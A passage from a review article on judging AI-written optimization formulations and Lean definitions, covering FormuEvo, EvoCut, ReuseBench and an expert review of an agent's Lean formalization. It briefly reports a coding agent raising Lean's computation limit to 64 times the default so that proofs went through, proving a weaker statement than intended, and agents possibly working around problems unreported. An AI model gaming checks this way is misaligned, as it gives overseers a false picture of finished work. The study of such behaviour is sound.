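FormuEvo checks correctness only by comparing optimal values on sample instances, which is weak evidence, and two of the printed formulations contain errors. One warehouse constraint sensibly excludes inferior plans by letting warehouse B open only if warehouse A does, when A is at least as good in capacity, opening cost and every delivery cost. But if A and B are identical, the constraint as printed applies in both directions, so the solver has to open both or neither, even if one would be enough. The sample instances may never include identical warehouses, so the comparison could miss this error, which could easily arise with a company's data.

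The traveling salesman formulation forbids every three-city loop that includes the first city. Robbins and colleagues showed that this EvoCut rule is invalid when there are exactly three cities. The FormuEvo instances all have at least 30 cities, so the exception does not affect them.

Both errors are easy to fix, and neither casts much doubt on the timings. But a search that rewards speed tends to favor constraints that exclude more plans, so it needs a stricter test of correctness than an ordinary benchmark. Requiring a Lean proof that covers all data, like the ones Robbins and colleagues use, would have exposed both errors.

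### What language models write by default

Yuan and colleagues also tested ORLM and StepORLM, two language models trained to write correct formulations, with as many attempts per problem as FormuEvo had. The models' correct answers were nearly always the textbook formulation or a close variant. For job-shop scheduling, ORLM instead divided time into slots, and the solver reached the 600-second limit on every instance with that formulation. When the prompts asked for more varied or efficient formulations, the answers were incorrect, infeasible or meaningless.

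In tests by Li and colleagues, general-purpose language models wrote formulations that solved faster than conventional ones but more slowly than expert ones. The tests covered 11 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used a new benchmark of 561 tasks called EfficientOpt. Each task has two trusted formulations, a conventional one and an expert one that exploits the structure of the problem. On the tasks each model solved correctly, total solver time was 0.46 to 0.66 times that of the conventional formulations and 1.49 to 2.03 times that of the expert ones. The tasks were designed so that a particular expert technique would apply, so the gap between the models' formulations and expert ones is probably smaller on ordinary problems.

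In these results, accuracy is at best a loose guide to whether a language model chooses a fast formulation. Across the 11 language models, the correlation between accuracy and solver time relative to the expert is about −0.5, so the more accurate ones tended to write faster formulations. The ranking changes at the top, though, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 512 tasks correctly with formulations that took 1.68 times as long to solve as the expert's, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 442 with formulations that took 1.49 times as long. The correlation is uncertain because there are only 11 language models and each solved a different set of tasks.

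The size of a formulation is an even worse guide to solving time. Of 735 correct formulations that were smaller than the expert's, 449 took longer to solve.

*Right Answers, Costly Models* describes a system trained on feedback about both correctness and solver efficiency. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its formulations solved faster than those of the comparison systems at every problem size, with larger gains on larger instances. Some of the gain came from adding variables so that each constraint had fewer terms.

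### Adding constraints to an existing formulation

EvoCut adds new constraints to a formulation and leaves the original variables and constraints unchanged. *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, renamed SAGE. A language model proposes constraints, and the system tests them on two sample instances. To pass, they must allow a recorded optimal solution on both instances and exclude the relaxation's fractional optimum on at least one. The system then ranks those that pass by how much they help Gurobi on ten other instances.

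The table shows the results on separate test sets. The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxation's optimum and the true optimum, as a percentage of the true optimum. It covers only instances where the true optimum is known. In the small warehouse example, the combined constraints have a gap of 50%. The speedup is an average over several levels of precision.

| Problem | Gap before | Gap after | Speedup |
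|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitated warehouses | 24.9% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 48.3% | 2.9% | 3.3 |
| Traveling salesman | 21.9% | 9.0% | 2.9 |
| Power plant scheduling | 0.57% | 0.43% | 1.3 |
| Olympiad tiling problem | 90.0% | 26.2% | 1.3 |
| Network design | 25.5% | 24.6% | 1.0 |

The warehouse row contrasts with FormuEvo's result. Here the system added the separate constraints to the combined ones, along with several others, and the solver became four times as fast. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because in this version each customer must use a single warehouse, and the other added constraints may account for much of the gain. Overall, tighter relaxations went with faster solving, but the speedup was not proportional to the tightening. For example, the tiling problem was solved only slightly faster even though most of its gap was closed.

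Yazdani and colleagues later checked the selected constraints against 287 test instances with proven optimal plans and found that they excluded none of those plans. This is reassuring for typical data, but the printed traveling salesman constraints still contain the three-city error.

Adding constraints to a poor formulation also does not always make it as good as a different formulation. In the FormuEvo tests, the solver solved 62 of 100 hard instances with the textbook traveling salesman formulation and 92 with EvoCut's improved version. It solved all 100 with the flow formulation, without added constraints.

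### The same formulations in other solvers

Yuan and colleagues repeated the traveling salesman and job-shop tests with COPT, another commercial solver, and with SCIP, an academic one. The table gives the number of 100-city instances solved, out of 100.

| Formulation | Gurobi | COPT | SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 62 | 8 | 11 |
| Flow | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Tightest relaxation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Textbook with EvoCut's constraints | 92 | 41 | 6 |
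| FormuEvo, evolved with Gurobi | 100 | 96 | 9 |
| FormuEvo, evolved with the solver shown | 100 | 96 | 38 |

SCIP solved 11 instances with the textbook formulation and none with the flow formulation, the reverse of the order with the other two solvers. The order also depends on the number of cities. At 50 cities, SCIP was faster with the flow formulation (44 seconds) than with the textbook one (62 seconds). At that size, COPT was faster with the tightest relaxation than with the textbook formulation, while Gurobi took more than 13 times as long with the tightest relaxation.

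A formulation tuned for one solver can also lose much of its advantage in another. SCIP solved 47 of 100 hard job-shop instances with the formulation that FormuEvo evolved using Gurobi, and 94 with the one it evolved using SCIP. EvoCut's constraints transferred somewhat better. Yazdani and colleagues found them using Gurobi and then tested them in HiGHS, a free solver. After 2,000 seconds, the constraints had reduced the average gap between the best plan found and the best bound on all seven test problems, though usually by less than in Gurobi. For job-shop scheduling, the average reduction over the whole run was 62% in Gurobi and 21% in HiGHS.

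### Solving time as a grade

Solving time ranks correct formulations, which tests of equivalence cannot do, and no expert has to decide in advance which formulation is best. A benchmark can run the solver on the same instances with each correct formulation and report how many instances it finishes within the time limit.

Because the ranking of formulations can reverse between solvers, a score based on solving time has to be reported with the solver, its version and the instance sizes. A benchmark could report results separately for several solvers and sizes, since an average would hide that the flow formulation is excellent in one solver and useless in another. If the answerer is judged on its choice of formulation, it should also be told which solver will be used and roughly how large the data will be, because otherwise the score partly measures luck.

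Solving times also vary between computers, so Li and colleagues report Gurobi's count of computational work as well as the time in seconds. By that count, the language models' formulations needed 1.77 to 2.22 times as much work as the expert's.

Before the solver starts, the code has to prepare the data and build the formulation in memory. Including this time in the measurement reversed the comparison with the expert's formulation in 8.6% of 4,148 cases. On one task about choosing production technologies, GPT-5.5's direct formulation took the solver about 236 times as long as the expert's. With preparation time included, Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct formulation of the same task took 16.18 seconds, and the expert's took 16.27.

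The choice of summary statistic also matters. For each language model in that study, the slowest tenth of correct runs used 68% to 76% of the total solver time. A total would therefore depend mostly on those runs, while a median would be almost unaffected by them, even though they may be the ones a company notices.

A benchmark should check that a formulation is correct before comparing solving times, because leaving out a constraint can make a problem easier. In the EfficientOpt tests, Gurobi reported an optimal solution for 4,602 programs, and 338 of those had the wrong optimal value. Rewarding speed can encourage such omissions, so a benchmark that does so should use several data sets or one of the stronger equivalence tests. It would also have to permit constraints that exclude only inferior plans, such as a corrected version of FormuEvo's warehouse rule.

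### Whether better solvers will make the choice matter less

If solvers keep improving, they may automatically turn any reasonable formulation into a good one, and a benchmark that rewards choosing a good formulation would be testing an increasingly outdated skill. Modern solvers already do some of this by simplifying a formulation before they start and adding cuts as they run. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which constraints that experts once recommended interfered with these routines and slowed the solver down.

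Yazdani and colleagues tested part of this idea by switching off Gurobi's own cuts. Without them, EvoCut's constraints reduced the remaining distance to the optimum by an average of 54% on the traveling salesman problem and 81% on the warehouse problem. With Gurobi's cuts on, the reductions were 25% and 53%, so those cuts were already providing some of the same benefit. But a better solver can also make a good formulation more useful. Turning on Gurobi's cuts raised the reduction from 17% to 57% on a pickup-and-delivery problem and from 3% to 15% on network design.

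The differences also grow with the size of the problem. Gurobi took about 7 times as long to solve the textbook traveling salesman formulation as FormuEvo's at 30 cities, 11 times at 50 and 24 times at 100. The last figure is an underestimate, because unfinished runs count as 600 seconds. A faster solver makes the 30-city difference unimportant, but people with faster solvers also attempt larger problems. The tests used Gurobi 10.0, which dates from 2022, and newer versions may well rank these formulations differently, but the tests give little reason to expect the differences to disappear.

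Systems like FormuEvo pose a more serious challenge. If a program can turn a textbook formulation into a fast one for $2 and a few hours of computing, the first choice matters less, at least for a company that solves the same kind of problem every day. Yazdani and colleagues estimate that a company would have to reuse EvoCut's constraints in 238 solves for the traveling salesman problem, 345 for warehouses and 5,276 for network design before the time saved exceeds the 20 hours allowed for the search. For a problem that someone needs to solve only once, starting with a good formulation still takes much less time than searching for one.

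## Whether later mathematics can use a definition

A theorem in a proof library uses one particular definition of each concept it mentions. If a user chooses a different but equivalent definition, the theorem does not apply until someone proves that the two definitions agree. The choice matters less on paper, where mathematicians switch between equivalent definitions without comment.

### Perfect sets

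A set of points is perfect if it is closed and has no isolated points. The interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, is perfect. Adding the number 2 gives a set that is not perfect, because nothing else in the set is near 2. Equivalently, a set is perfect if it equals its derived set, which consists of all points that have other members of the set arbitrarily close to them. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Perfect set* entry gives both definitions, joined by "in other words".

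Mathlib uses the first version, under the name `Perfect`, and has a small collection of theorems about it. One is the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, which says that in many spaces, including every separable metric space, a closed set is the union of a countable set and a perfect set. This is also an exercise in *ProofNet*. With `Perfect`, the proof is a single reference to the library. With the derived set, it needs a conversion:

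```lean
variable {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X] [SecondCountableTopology X]

-- with Mathlib's predicate
example {A : Set X} (hA : IsClosed A) :
    ∃ V D : Set X, V.Countable ∧ Perfect D ∧ A = V ∪ D :=
  exists_countable_union_perfect_of_isClosed hA

-- with the definition written out
example {A : Set X} (hA : IsClosed A) :
    ∃ V D : Set X, V.Countable ∧ D = derivedSet D ∧ A = V ∪ D := by
  obtain ⟨V, D, hV, hD, h⟩ := exists_countable_union_perfect_of_isClosed hA
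  exact ⟨V, D, hV, perfect_iff_eq_derivedSet.mp hD, h⟩
```

The conversion takes one step here because the library theorem `perfect_iff_eq_derivedSet` already connects the two definitions. Without it, the user would have to prove the equivalence first. Even with it, the user has to convert between the definitions in every later proof that uses a library theorem about perfect sets. Ilin and Nugent (2026) call this kind of work "transport pain" in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, and a good definition in their sense avoids it.

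Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that `Perfect` did not exist when *ProofNet* came out, so the original version writes the definition by hand, as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. Writing it by hand also risks error. In Mathlib, every member of a set is a cluster point of that set, even an isolated one, and the documentation warns that an accumulation point is something different. If the hand-written version uses Mathlib's cluster points, every closed set satisfies it. The exercise is then trivial, because the closed set itself counts as perfect and the countable set can be empty.

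### Limits

In the textbook definition of a limit, f(x) tends to L as x approaches a if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a. A limit at infinity needs a different definition, in which x is larger than some bound. There are at least eight ways for x to approach a point or infinity. It can approach a from the left, from the right or from both sides, in each case with or without reaching a, and it can go to plus or minus infinity.

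This variety is a problem for a library. Suppose f(x) tends to b as x approaches a, and g(y) tends to c as y approaches b. Then g(f(x)) tends to c as x approaches a. Each of the three approaches, to a, b and c, can be any of the eight kinds, so the library would need 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 versions of this one theorem.

Mathlib avoids this with filters. A filter is a collection of sets that specifies what "close enough" means. The filter for approaching 3 contains every set that includes an open interval around 3, and the filter for approaching infinity contains every set that includes all numbers beyond some point. A single definition then covers every case. A function f tends from filter F to filter G if, for every set S in G, the set of all x with f(x) in S belongs to F.

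The Lean community's *Maths in Lean* includes the statement that 2x tends to 6 as x tends to 3:

```lean
example : Tendsto (fun x : ℝ ↦ 2 * x) (𝓝 3) (𝓝 6) := sorry
```

Here `𝓝 3` is the filter for approaching 3. To recover the textbook version, let S be the set of numbers within ε of 6. The numbers x with 2x in S are those within ε/2 of 3, so δ = ε/2 works.

The theorem about g(f(x)) now needs only one version, and its proof takes two steps. If S is in the last filter, then the set of all y with g(y) in S is in the middle filter, so the set of all x with g(f(x)) in S is in the first filter.

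*Mathematics in Lean* describes filters as essential for formalizing mathematics effectively, but acknowledges that many working mathematicians do not know them well. For someone who needs only one limit, an ε-δ definition is just as short and easier to read. The advantage of filters appears only after many theorems, so a benchmark that grades one statement at a time cannot detect it.

### How Mathlib's definitions were replaced

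Definitions as useful as these were rarely the first attempt. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describe the usual process as trial and error. Developers write a definition, prove standard theorems about it, and rewrite it if the proofs are awkward. Much of the awkwardness comes from Lean's rule that every object has exactly one type, such as "natural number" or "vertex of this graph". Using an object where a different type is needed requires a conversion.

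For example, Mathlib's definition of a graph from around 2020 makes the vertices a type of their own. This works well until a proof deletes a vertex, because the smaller graph then has a new vertex type. Suppose a graph has vertices 1 to 4, and one proof deletes 4 and then 3 while another deletes 3 and then 4. The results are the same graph on paper, but they have different types in Lean, so the claim that they are equal does not type-check. Graph theorists constantly delete vertices and contract edges, so their proofs accumulate conversions between these types.

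A newer definition, in Mathlib as of May 2025, treats the vertices as a set inside a larger fixed type. Deleting a vertex changes the set but not the type, so deleting two vertices in either order gives graphs that Lean can compare directly. Users must repeatedly prove that the vertices they mention belong to the set, but automation handles many of these proofs. Gusakov and colleagues consider the benefit worth the extra proofs, and say that the earlier definition was a necessary step toward the newer one.

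The newer graph definition borrows its approach from Mathlib's definition of a matroid. A matroid generalizes linear independence by specifying which subsets of a given set count as independent. Mathematicians can define one through its independent sets or through its bases, which are the largest independent sets. Either is enough, but Mathlib's definition includes both, along with a condition that connects them, so that later proofs can directly use whichever they need. To create a matroid, a user can supply just one set of axioms, and a helper function fills in the rest.

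Associativity was hard to state for graded rings, which are rings split into indexed pieces. If x, y and z come from pieces i, j and k, then (xy)z belongs to piece (i + j) + k and x(yz) to piece i + (j + k). These are the same piece, but Lean does not equate them automatically, so it rejected the equation (xy)z = x(yz) as badly formed. The developers compared several designs before choosing one that avoids the problem.

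The most surprising case is the continuous functional calculus, which applies a function such as the square root to a matrix or a more general operator a. Textbooks describe it as an isomorphism whose inputs are continuous functions on the spectrum of a (for a matrix, its eigenvalues). The first Lean version followed the textbook and was mathematically correct. However, a user who wanted a square root first had to restrict the function to the spectrum and attach a proof of continuity. The replacement accepts any function from the complex numbers to the complex numbers, and returns 0 if the function is not continuous on the spectrum. This definition no longer says that the map is an isomorphism, which separate lemmas have to recover. But a user can now write the rule for composing functions in one line:

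```lean
cfc (g ∘ f) a = cfc g (cfc f a)
```

A grader that compared this definition with the textbook's would probably reject it, since the two do not even accept the same inputs.

Mathlib also changed its definition of a fraction field, the smallest field that contains a given ring such as the integers. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) reports that the new definition uses a characterizing property instead of a single construction. A theorem about any field with that property applies directly to Mathlib's rational numbers, but a theorem about one constructed field of fractions would not, because the rational numbers have their own construction.

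Gusakov and colleagues advise writers to start with a workable definition and expect to change it. AI agents seem less likely than people to make such changes. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) gave agents each earlier state of the code from nine human Lean projects, asked them to take the next step, and compared the results with what people had done. People removed 4,913 definitions (a count that includes lemmas), while Gemini 3.1 Pro removed 618, Claude Opus 4.6 removed 408 and GPT-5.2 removed 57. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because an agent that takes a single step has no time to discover that a definition is awkward. The agents also made most of their edits to statements containing `sorry`, which marks a visible gap, whereas nothing in the code marks a definition that needs replacing.

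### The case for formalizing whole theories

Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, argue that AI systems should formalize complete theories instead of separate statements. They divide a theory into four layers, using Euclidean geometry as the example:

- **Primitive notions and axioms**, such as points and the relation of lying on the same side of a line.
- **Further definitions** that combine these, such as angles and triangles.
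- **Tools**, including notation, lemmas and proof tactics.
- **Target theorems**, such as the Pythagorean theorem.

The best method they cite translated 71.4% of statements in the last layer correctly, but people had already built the three lower layers, which no method attempted at the time. In real projects, those layers are often most of the work. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, is a single statement, but formalizing its proof took 11 years and many interdependent definitions and lemmas.

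Min and colleagues consider the objection that statement-by-statement translation already works, since recent projects have used it to formalize difficult theorems. In these projects, an AI agent is given a blueprint, a detailed plan of definitions and small lemmas to formalize in order. Min and colleagues reply that experts still have to write the blueprints, and that the projects depend on definitions already in Mathlib. They also argue that major advances often need new concepts. In one of their examples, Alexander Grothendieck's étale cohomology allowed Pierre Deligne to complete the proof of the Weil conjectures, which concern counting solutions to equations. A system that only translates statements into existing definitions would not develop new concepts of this kind.

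The argument is convincing for subjects that Mathlib does not cover, but it does not show that AI systems are bad at the lower layers, because nobody had tested them there. The only dedicated benchmarks for definitions that Min and colleagues found contain 56 definitions from Wikipedia and 30 from research papers. Systems that formalize whole theories have since appeared, such as *FormaTheoria* (2026), which constructs the definitions and supporting results that its target theorems need. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to logic.

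### How ReuseBench tests definitions

ReuseBench, the benchmark introduced in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, tests whether later statements can use the definitions that an AI system writes. It covers eight theories:

- mixing times of Markov chains (how quickly a random process settles down)
- random walks on graphs
- the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism
- covering numbers and singular values
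- error-correcting codes
- symmetric polynomials
- entropy and Ruzsa distance
- the price of anarchy in game theory

The benchmark uses theories that are not yet in Mathlib but whose prerequisites are, so a system has to write its own definitions without first building another large theory.

A system receives the 9 to 20 informal definitions for one theory and writes Lean versions with helper lemmas. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent described earlier then states the five layers of later results. A statement counts against the definitions if it needed a workaround (a revision, a wrapper or an unfaithful version). The agent reports its own workarounds, and an automatic procedure determines which statements they affect. A set of definitions passes only if no statement in any layer counts against it.

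The task had two versions. One used the textbook's wording, along with any conventions stated earlier in the book. The other used clarified wording, which spells out edge cases and missing assumptions. The last two columns of the table give the average share of statements that counted against the definitions.

| Layer | Statements | Textbook wording | Clarified wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic properties | 126 | 6.4% | 2.2% |
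| 2. Exercises and further properties | 101 | 15.0% | 4.1% |
| 3. Lemmas toward the main results | 65 | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| 4. Main results | 65 | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| 5. Research results | 53 | 12.8% | 7.5% |

The layers contain 410 statements built on 102 definitions. Problems were less common among the basic properties than in any later layer, so checking only the basic properties would underestimate how common problems are. The table does not show how often a set of definitions passed the early layers and then failed, because one bad definition can cause problems in several layers.

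Each language model wrote two sets of definitions per theory, or 16 in all for each wording. The next table shows how many passed.

| Language model | Textbook wording | Clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 32 of 80 (40%) | 62 of 80 (77.5%) |

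One awkward definition out of 20 is enough to fail a set. With 16 sets per model, small differences such as 8 against 7 mean little. The wording had a much larger effect, in the same direction for all five models.

### Detecting bad definitions early

Replacing a definition is easiest before much depends on it. The same study therefore tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, could predict which definitions would pass. Of the 80 sets it used, 50 passed, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 62% of the time.

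The judge was right 65% of the time when given only the definitions, and 85% of the time when also given the Lean versions of the basic properties. Adding the second, third and fourth layers did not improve its accuracy further. Writing a set of definitions cost $4.32 on average, while stating the basic properties and running the judge five times cost $0.48, about 11% as much.

The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. By majority vote over five answers, the judge rejected 18 of the 50 good sets when it saw only the definitions. The reported accuracy and precision imply that it rejected fewer than five when it also saw the basic properties. It caught 21 of the 30 bad sets from the definitions alone and about 22 with the basic properties. The extra evidence therefore mainly prevents unnecessary rewriting of good definitions, and the judge still misses about a quarter of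 the bad sets.

The 85% figure also overstates the judge's ability to predict. A set fails if any layer has a problem, including the first, and the judge could see the first layer's results. A better test would include only sets that had no trouble with the basic properties and have the judge predict which would fail later.

### What a pass on ReuseBench means

A statement can count against a definition because the definition is wrong or because it is too narrow. The Markov chain theory shows the difference. A Markov chain moves at random between states, and these are two ways to define one:

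```lean
-- the states are the numbers 0, 1, ..., n − 1
structure NumberedChain (n : ℕ) where
  prob : Fin n → Fin n → ℝ
  nonneg : ∀ i j, 0 ≤ prob i j
  total : ∀ i, ∑ j, prob i j = 1

-- the states can be the members of any finite type
structure Chain (S : Type*) [Fintype S] where
  prob : S → S → ℝ
  nonneg : ∀ i j, 0 ≤ prob i j
  total : ∀ i, ∑ j, prob i j = 1
```

Any finite collection of states can be numbered, so the first definition loses no mathematical content, and the basic properties are equally easy to state with both. But the fourth layer includes results about shuffling cards, where each state is an ordering of the deck. The agent can use these orderings directly with the second definition, but with the first it would have to number them all and translate every swap of two cards into a statement about those numbers.

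Suppose a system wrote the second definition but omitted the condition `total`, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The definition would be unfaithful, and later theorems about it could be false. ReuseBench would count statements against this definition just as it would against the numbered one, so its scores mix faithfulness with fruitfulness. The large effect of clarified wording suggests that many failures came from missing edge cases and assumptions rather than from poor design, but the published totals do not separate these causes.

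The people who clarified the wording used the later layers to decide which edge cases and assumptions the definitions needed. This is sensible for an established theory but impossible for a new one whose later results do not exist yet. The 40% pass rate is probably closer to what these language models would achieve on a new theory.

The study leaves out proofs of the later results on the grounds that definitions mainly affect whether a result can be stated well, while proofs depend more on the available lemmas. Perfect sets are a counterexample, because any statement that uses `Perfect` can use the derived set instead, with no wrapper, so both definitions would pass. They differ only in the proofs, where `Perfect` gives direct access to the library's theorems.

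One agent also writes all the later statements, and different definitions might suit another agent, just as the best formulation of the traveling salesman problem depended on the solver. There is no clear sign that the agent favors its own style, since GPT-5.6 Sol's own definitions passed only 5 times out of 16 with textbook wording. The agent may also work around a problem without reporting it, which is harder to see. The researchers checked 20 of the statements that counted against definitions and confirmed a real defect or a poor choice in each. They do not mention a similar check of statements for which the agent reported no problem.

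Finally, ReuseBench cannot rank sets that pass, such as the 16 that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote from clarified wording.

### Reuse in finished libraries

Another approach is to measure how the parts of large libraries that AI systems have already written depend on each other. Asher and Pellegrino compared four such libraries with Mathlib and two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution. The table gives three of their measurements.

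| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Instances, as a share of declarations | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% |
| Private declarations | 1.1–4.1% | 14.0–37.1% |
| Share of text in declarations used exactly once | 31–43% | 37–61% |

In Lean, an instance records that something belongs to a general class, for example that the integers form a ring. Every theorem about rings then applies to the integers automatically, so a library with few instances benefits less from general theorems. Other files cannot use private declarations.

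The first two differences are clear and do not seem to result from the libraries' purpose. Mathlib's community also maintains an archive of one-off proofs that nobody intends to build on. Like the AI-written proofs, these are long and contain many intermediate facts, but the archive has about as many instances and as few private declarations as ordinary human-written libraries. The third measure separates the groups less well because their ranges overlap.

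These statistics describe whole libraries, so they cannot identify a bad definition or compare two good ones. An instance or a public declaration also makes reuse possible but does not show that it happens. Asher and Pellegrino have not yet tested whether their measures improve when someone reorganizes a library well.

### Building on code written by agents

Similarly, a program can pass its tests and still be hard to extend. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured this difficulty directly with 1,377 tasks from real software projects. For each task, they removed the bodies of certain functions and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the existing tests and did not already solve the next task. An agent then attempted the next task once from the human version and once from the agent's.

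They tested four language models on four benchmarks. Success rates were lower with the agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, equal in one and higher in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes to professional software. Some of the other differences are unreliable. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on the smallest benchmark, for instance, was a difference of two tasks out of 16. The average drop was larger when the next task was to reorganize code (8.2 points) than when it was to fix a bug (about 4 points).

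Standard measures of code complexity did not explain which version would be easier to build on, so similar statistics may be a poor way to judge Lean libraries. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human version would report an error. Among tasks that succeeded from only one of the two versions, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change.

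The existing tests did not detect these changes in behavior, so some of the drop probably came from code that was subtly wrong, not from correct code that was hard to extend. Patel and colleagues also used language models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But their design includes a comparison with human-written work. ReuseBench has no human-written definitions for the same theories, so its results do not show how often an expert working from the same textbook would have passed.

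## Expert review of machine-written formal mathematics

Before anyone builds on a definition, an experienced library developer can often see that it will cause trouble and explain why. Tests like ReuseBench and statistics about whole libraries do not provide such explanations. Mathlib requires human review of every contribution, and researchers have begun to apply the same standard to mathematics written by AI systems.

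### One theorem, reviewed twice

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent describe an AI-written formalization of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. An expert reviewed the formalization, AI agents revised it, and the same expert reviewed it again. The theorem concerns sheaves, which attach data to each open set of a space so that matching local pieces fit together. Every sheaf has a sequence of cohomology groups, numbered from 0. Those from number 1 on measure how local solutions to a problem can fail to combine into a global one. The theorem says that, for a large class of spaces, all the groups numbered above the space's dimension are zero.

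Ilin and Nugent wrote the theorem's Lean statement themselves. They used only definitions already in Mathlib, so the coding agent, Claude Code, could not make the theorem trivial by redefining something in it. They then gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. After nine active days, it had written about 5,000 lines of Lean with no `sorry` left.

The agent had some help in this phase, as most of the changes came from interactive sessions. One author intervened when the agent kept raising Lean's limit on computation, at one point to 64 times the default. Restoring the default increased the number of gaps from 3 to 24. The agent closed them again, partly by splitting long proofs into smaller lemmas.

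One author, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. The proof had the right overall structure, which the paper calls remarkable for an agent with so little guidance. Most of the criticism was about what another mathematician could do with the code.

### One good definition out of 62

The proof needed concepts that Mathlib lacked, and the agent wrote 62 definitions of its own. The expert considered only one of them well made.

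A typical poor definition was the one for a finitely generated subsheaf, which is the smaller sheaf generated by finitely many pieces of data from a sheaf, much as a few vectors span a subspace. The agent defined this only for data that can be added and subtracted, and only on topological spaces, because the proof needed nothing more. The idea also makes sense for data that can be multiplied, and for sites, which generalize topological spaces. Anyone who needs these cases has to write a broader definition and convert every useful theorem to it, which Ilin and Nugent warn can be harder than starting again. They argue that a human library designer would write the general definition first and derive the special case from it.

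Other definitions only gave a new name to something simple. One said roughly that a number is less than the dimension of a space. In Lean, it would look something like this (the name is invented):

```lean
def BelowDim (n : ℕ) (X : Type*) [TopologicalSpace X] : Prop :=
  n < topologicalKrullDim X
```

The name `BelowDim` makes later proofs harder. Lean's simplifier works from the form of the goal, so it does not apply Mathlib's theorems about `<` to `BelowDim n X` until someone unfolds the definition. The agent made a similar mistake when it renamed Mathlib's notion of height using `def`, which hides the original from most automation, instead of `abbrev`, which would have left it visible. It then had to unfold the new name every time it used the definition.

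Duplicates can cause more confusing errors. One definition, `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, was equivalent to Mathlib's existing `sheafSections`. A user might record that the duplicate respects addition when Mathlib already contains the same fact about the original, and Lean can treat the two records as different objects. A proof that replaces the duplicate with the original may then fail, even though the two are provably equal.

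The one good definition, `TopCat.closedIncl`, describes the inclusion of a closed set in a larger space. Mathlib already had the corresponding definition for open sets, along with basic theorems that the agent probably copied. This is therefore only weak evidence that the agent could design a definition without a similar one to follow.

### What the agents repaired

Claude Code and Codex (now the name of OpenAI's coding agent) spent two weeks working through a checklist based on the review. The table summarizes the expert's two assessments.

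| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Files | confusing names and organization | fixed |
| Theorem statements | mostly too narrow to reuse | every requested change made |
| Proofs | long and hard to read | better, but uneven |
| Interface | proofs kept unfolding definitions | later files cleaner, interface bloated |
| Definitions | dozens of narrow or unnecessary ones | no noticeable improvement |

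Several theorem statements assumed that a short exact sequence (a standard way of linking three objects) came from a particular construction, although the results held for every such sequence. The agents removed the extra assumption. Elsewhere, Claude Code had set out to prove that x = y but proved only that if x = 0, then y = 0, which was enough for the next step. The agents restored the stronger statements, even when this meant changing a lot of other code. But when asked to look for further improvements of this kind, they found only a few artificial ones.

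The expert also asked for an interface to cohomology, a set of basic theorems that would let later proofs use cohomology without unfolding its definition. The agents created a separate file for it, which made the rest of the proof cleaner, but they added a new lemma whenever a later proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A human designer would have looked for a few central properties from which the rest follow. The agents did better with an interface for dimension, a much simpler concept.

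Ilin and Nugent attribute the pattern to how easy it is to tell when a task is finished. An agent can check that it has renamed a file or removed a hypothesis, but whether a definition will suit future projects depends on work that has not been done yet.

### How much one case can show

The study covers one project and one reviewer, who is also an author and knew which version was which. It has no human-written formalization of the same theorem for comparison. This matters for the count of 1 in 62 because Mathlib's own definitions often took several attempts, and a reviewer might also reject many definitions in an expert's first draft. The agent's original task was also to prove a theorem, not to build a library.

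The contrast between the categories is more convincing than the count, because a reviewer who was too harsh would have no obvious reason to be satisfied with the files and the requested generalizations but not the definitions.

The study dates from spring 2026, and newer systems may do better. Claude Fable 5.1 passed ReuseBench every time with clarified wording, though it did not have to choose which concepts to define, because those came from a textbook.

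Some of the expert's complaints also apply to other projects. The expert criticized proofs that contain many intermediate claims where reusable lemmas would have been better. Asher and Pellegrino counted 0.81 to 3.22 such claims per theorem in four AI-written libraries, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in three human-written ones. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 per theorem, so the purpose of the code explains part of the difference.

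Counting is less useful for judging definitions, because the number of theorems about a definition doesn't show whether they are well chosen. In the AI-written libraries, 30% to 54% of definitions have fewer than three theorems about them, compared with 43% to 57% in the human-written ones. The AI-written definitions look slightly better supported by this measure, but the cohomology file had too many lemmas.

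### Whether experts agree

Ilin and Nugent suggest evaluating AI systems by having experts review their formal proofs after a proof checker accepts them, then measuring how well the systems respond to the reviews. Such a score would be reliable only if different experts gave similar verdicts.

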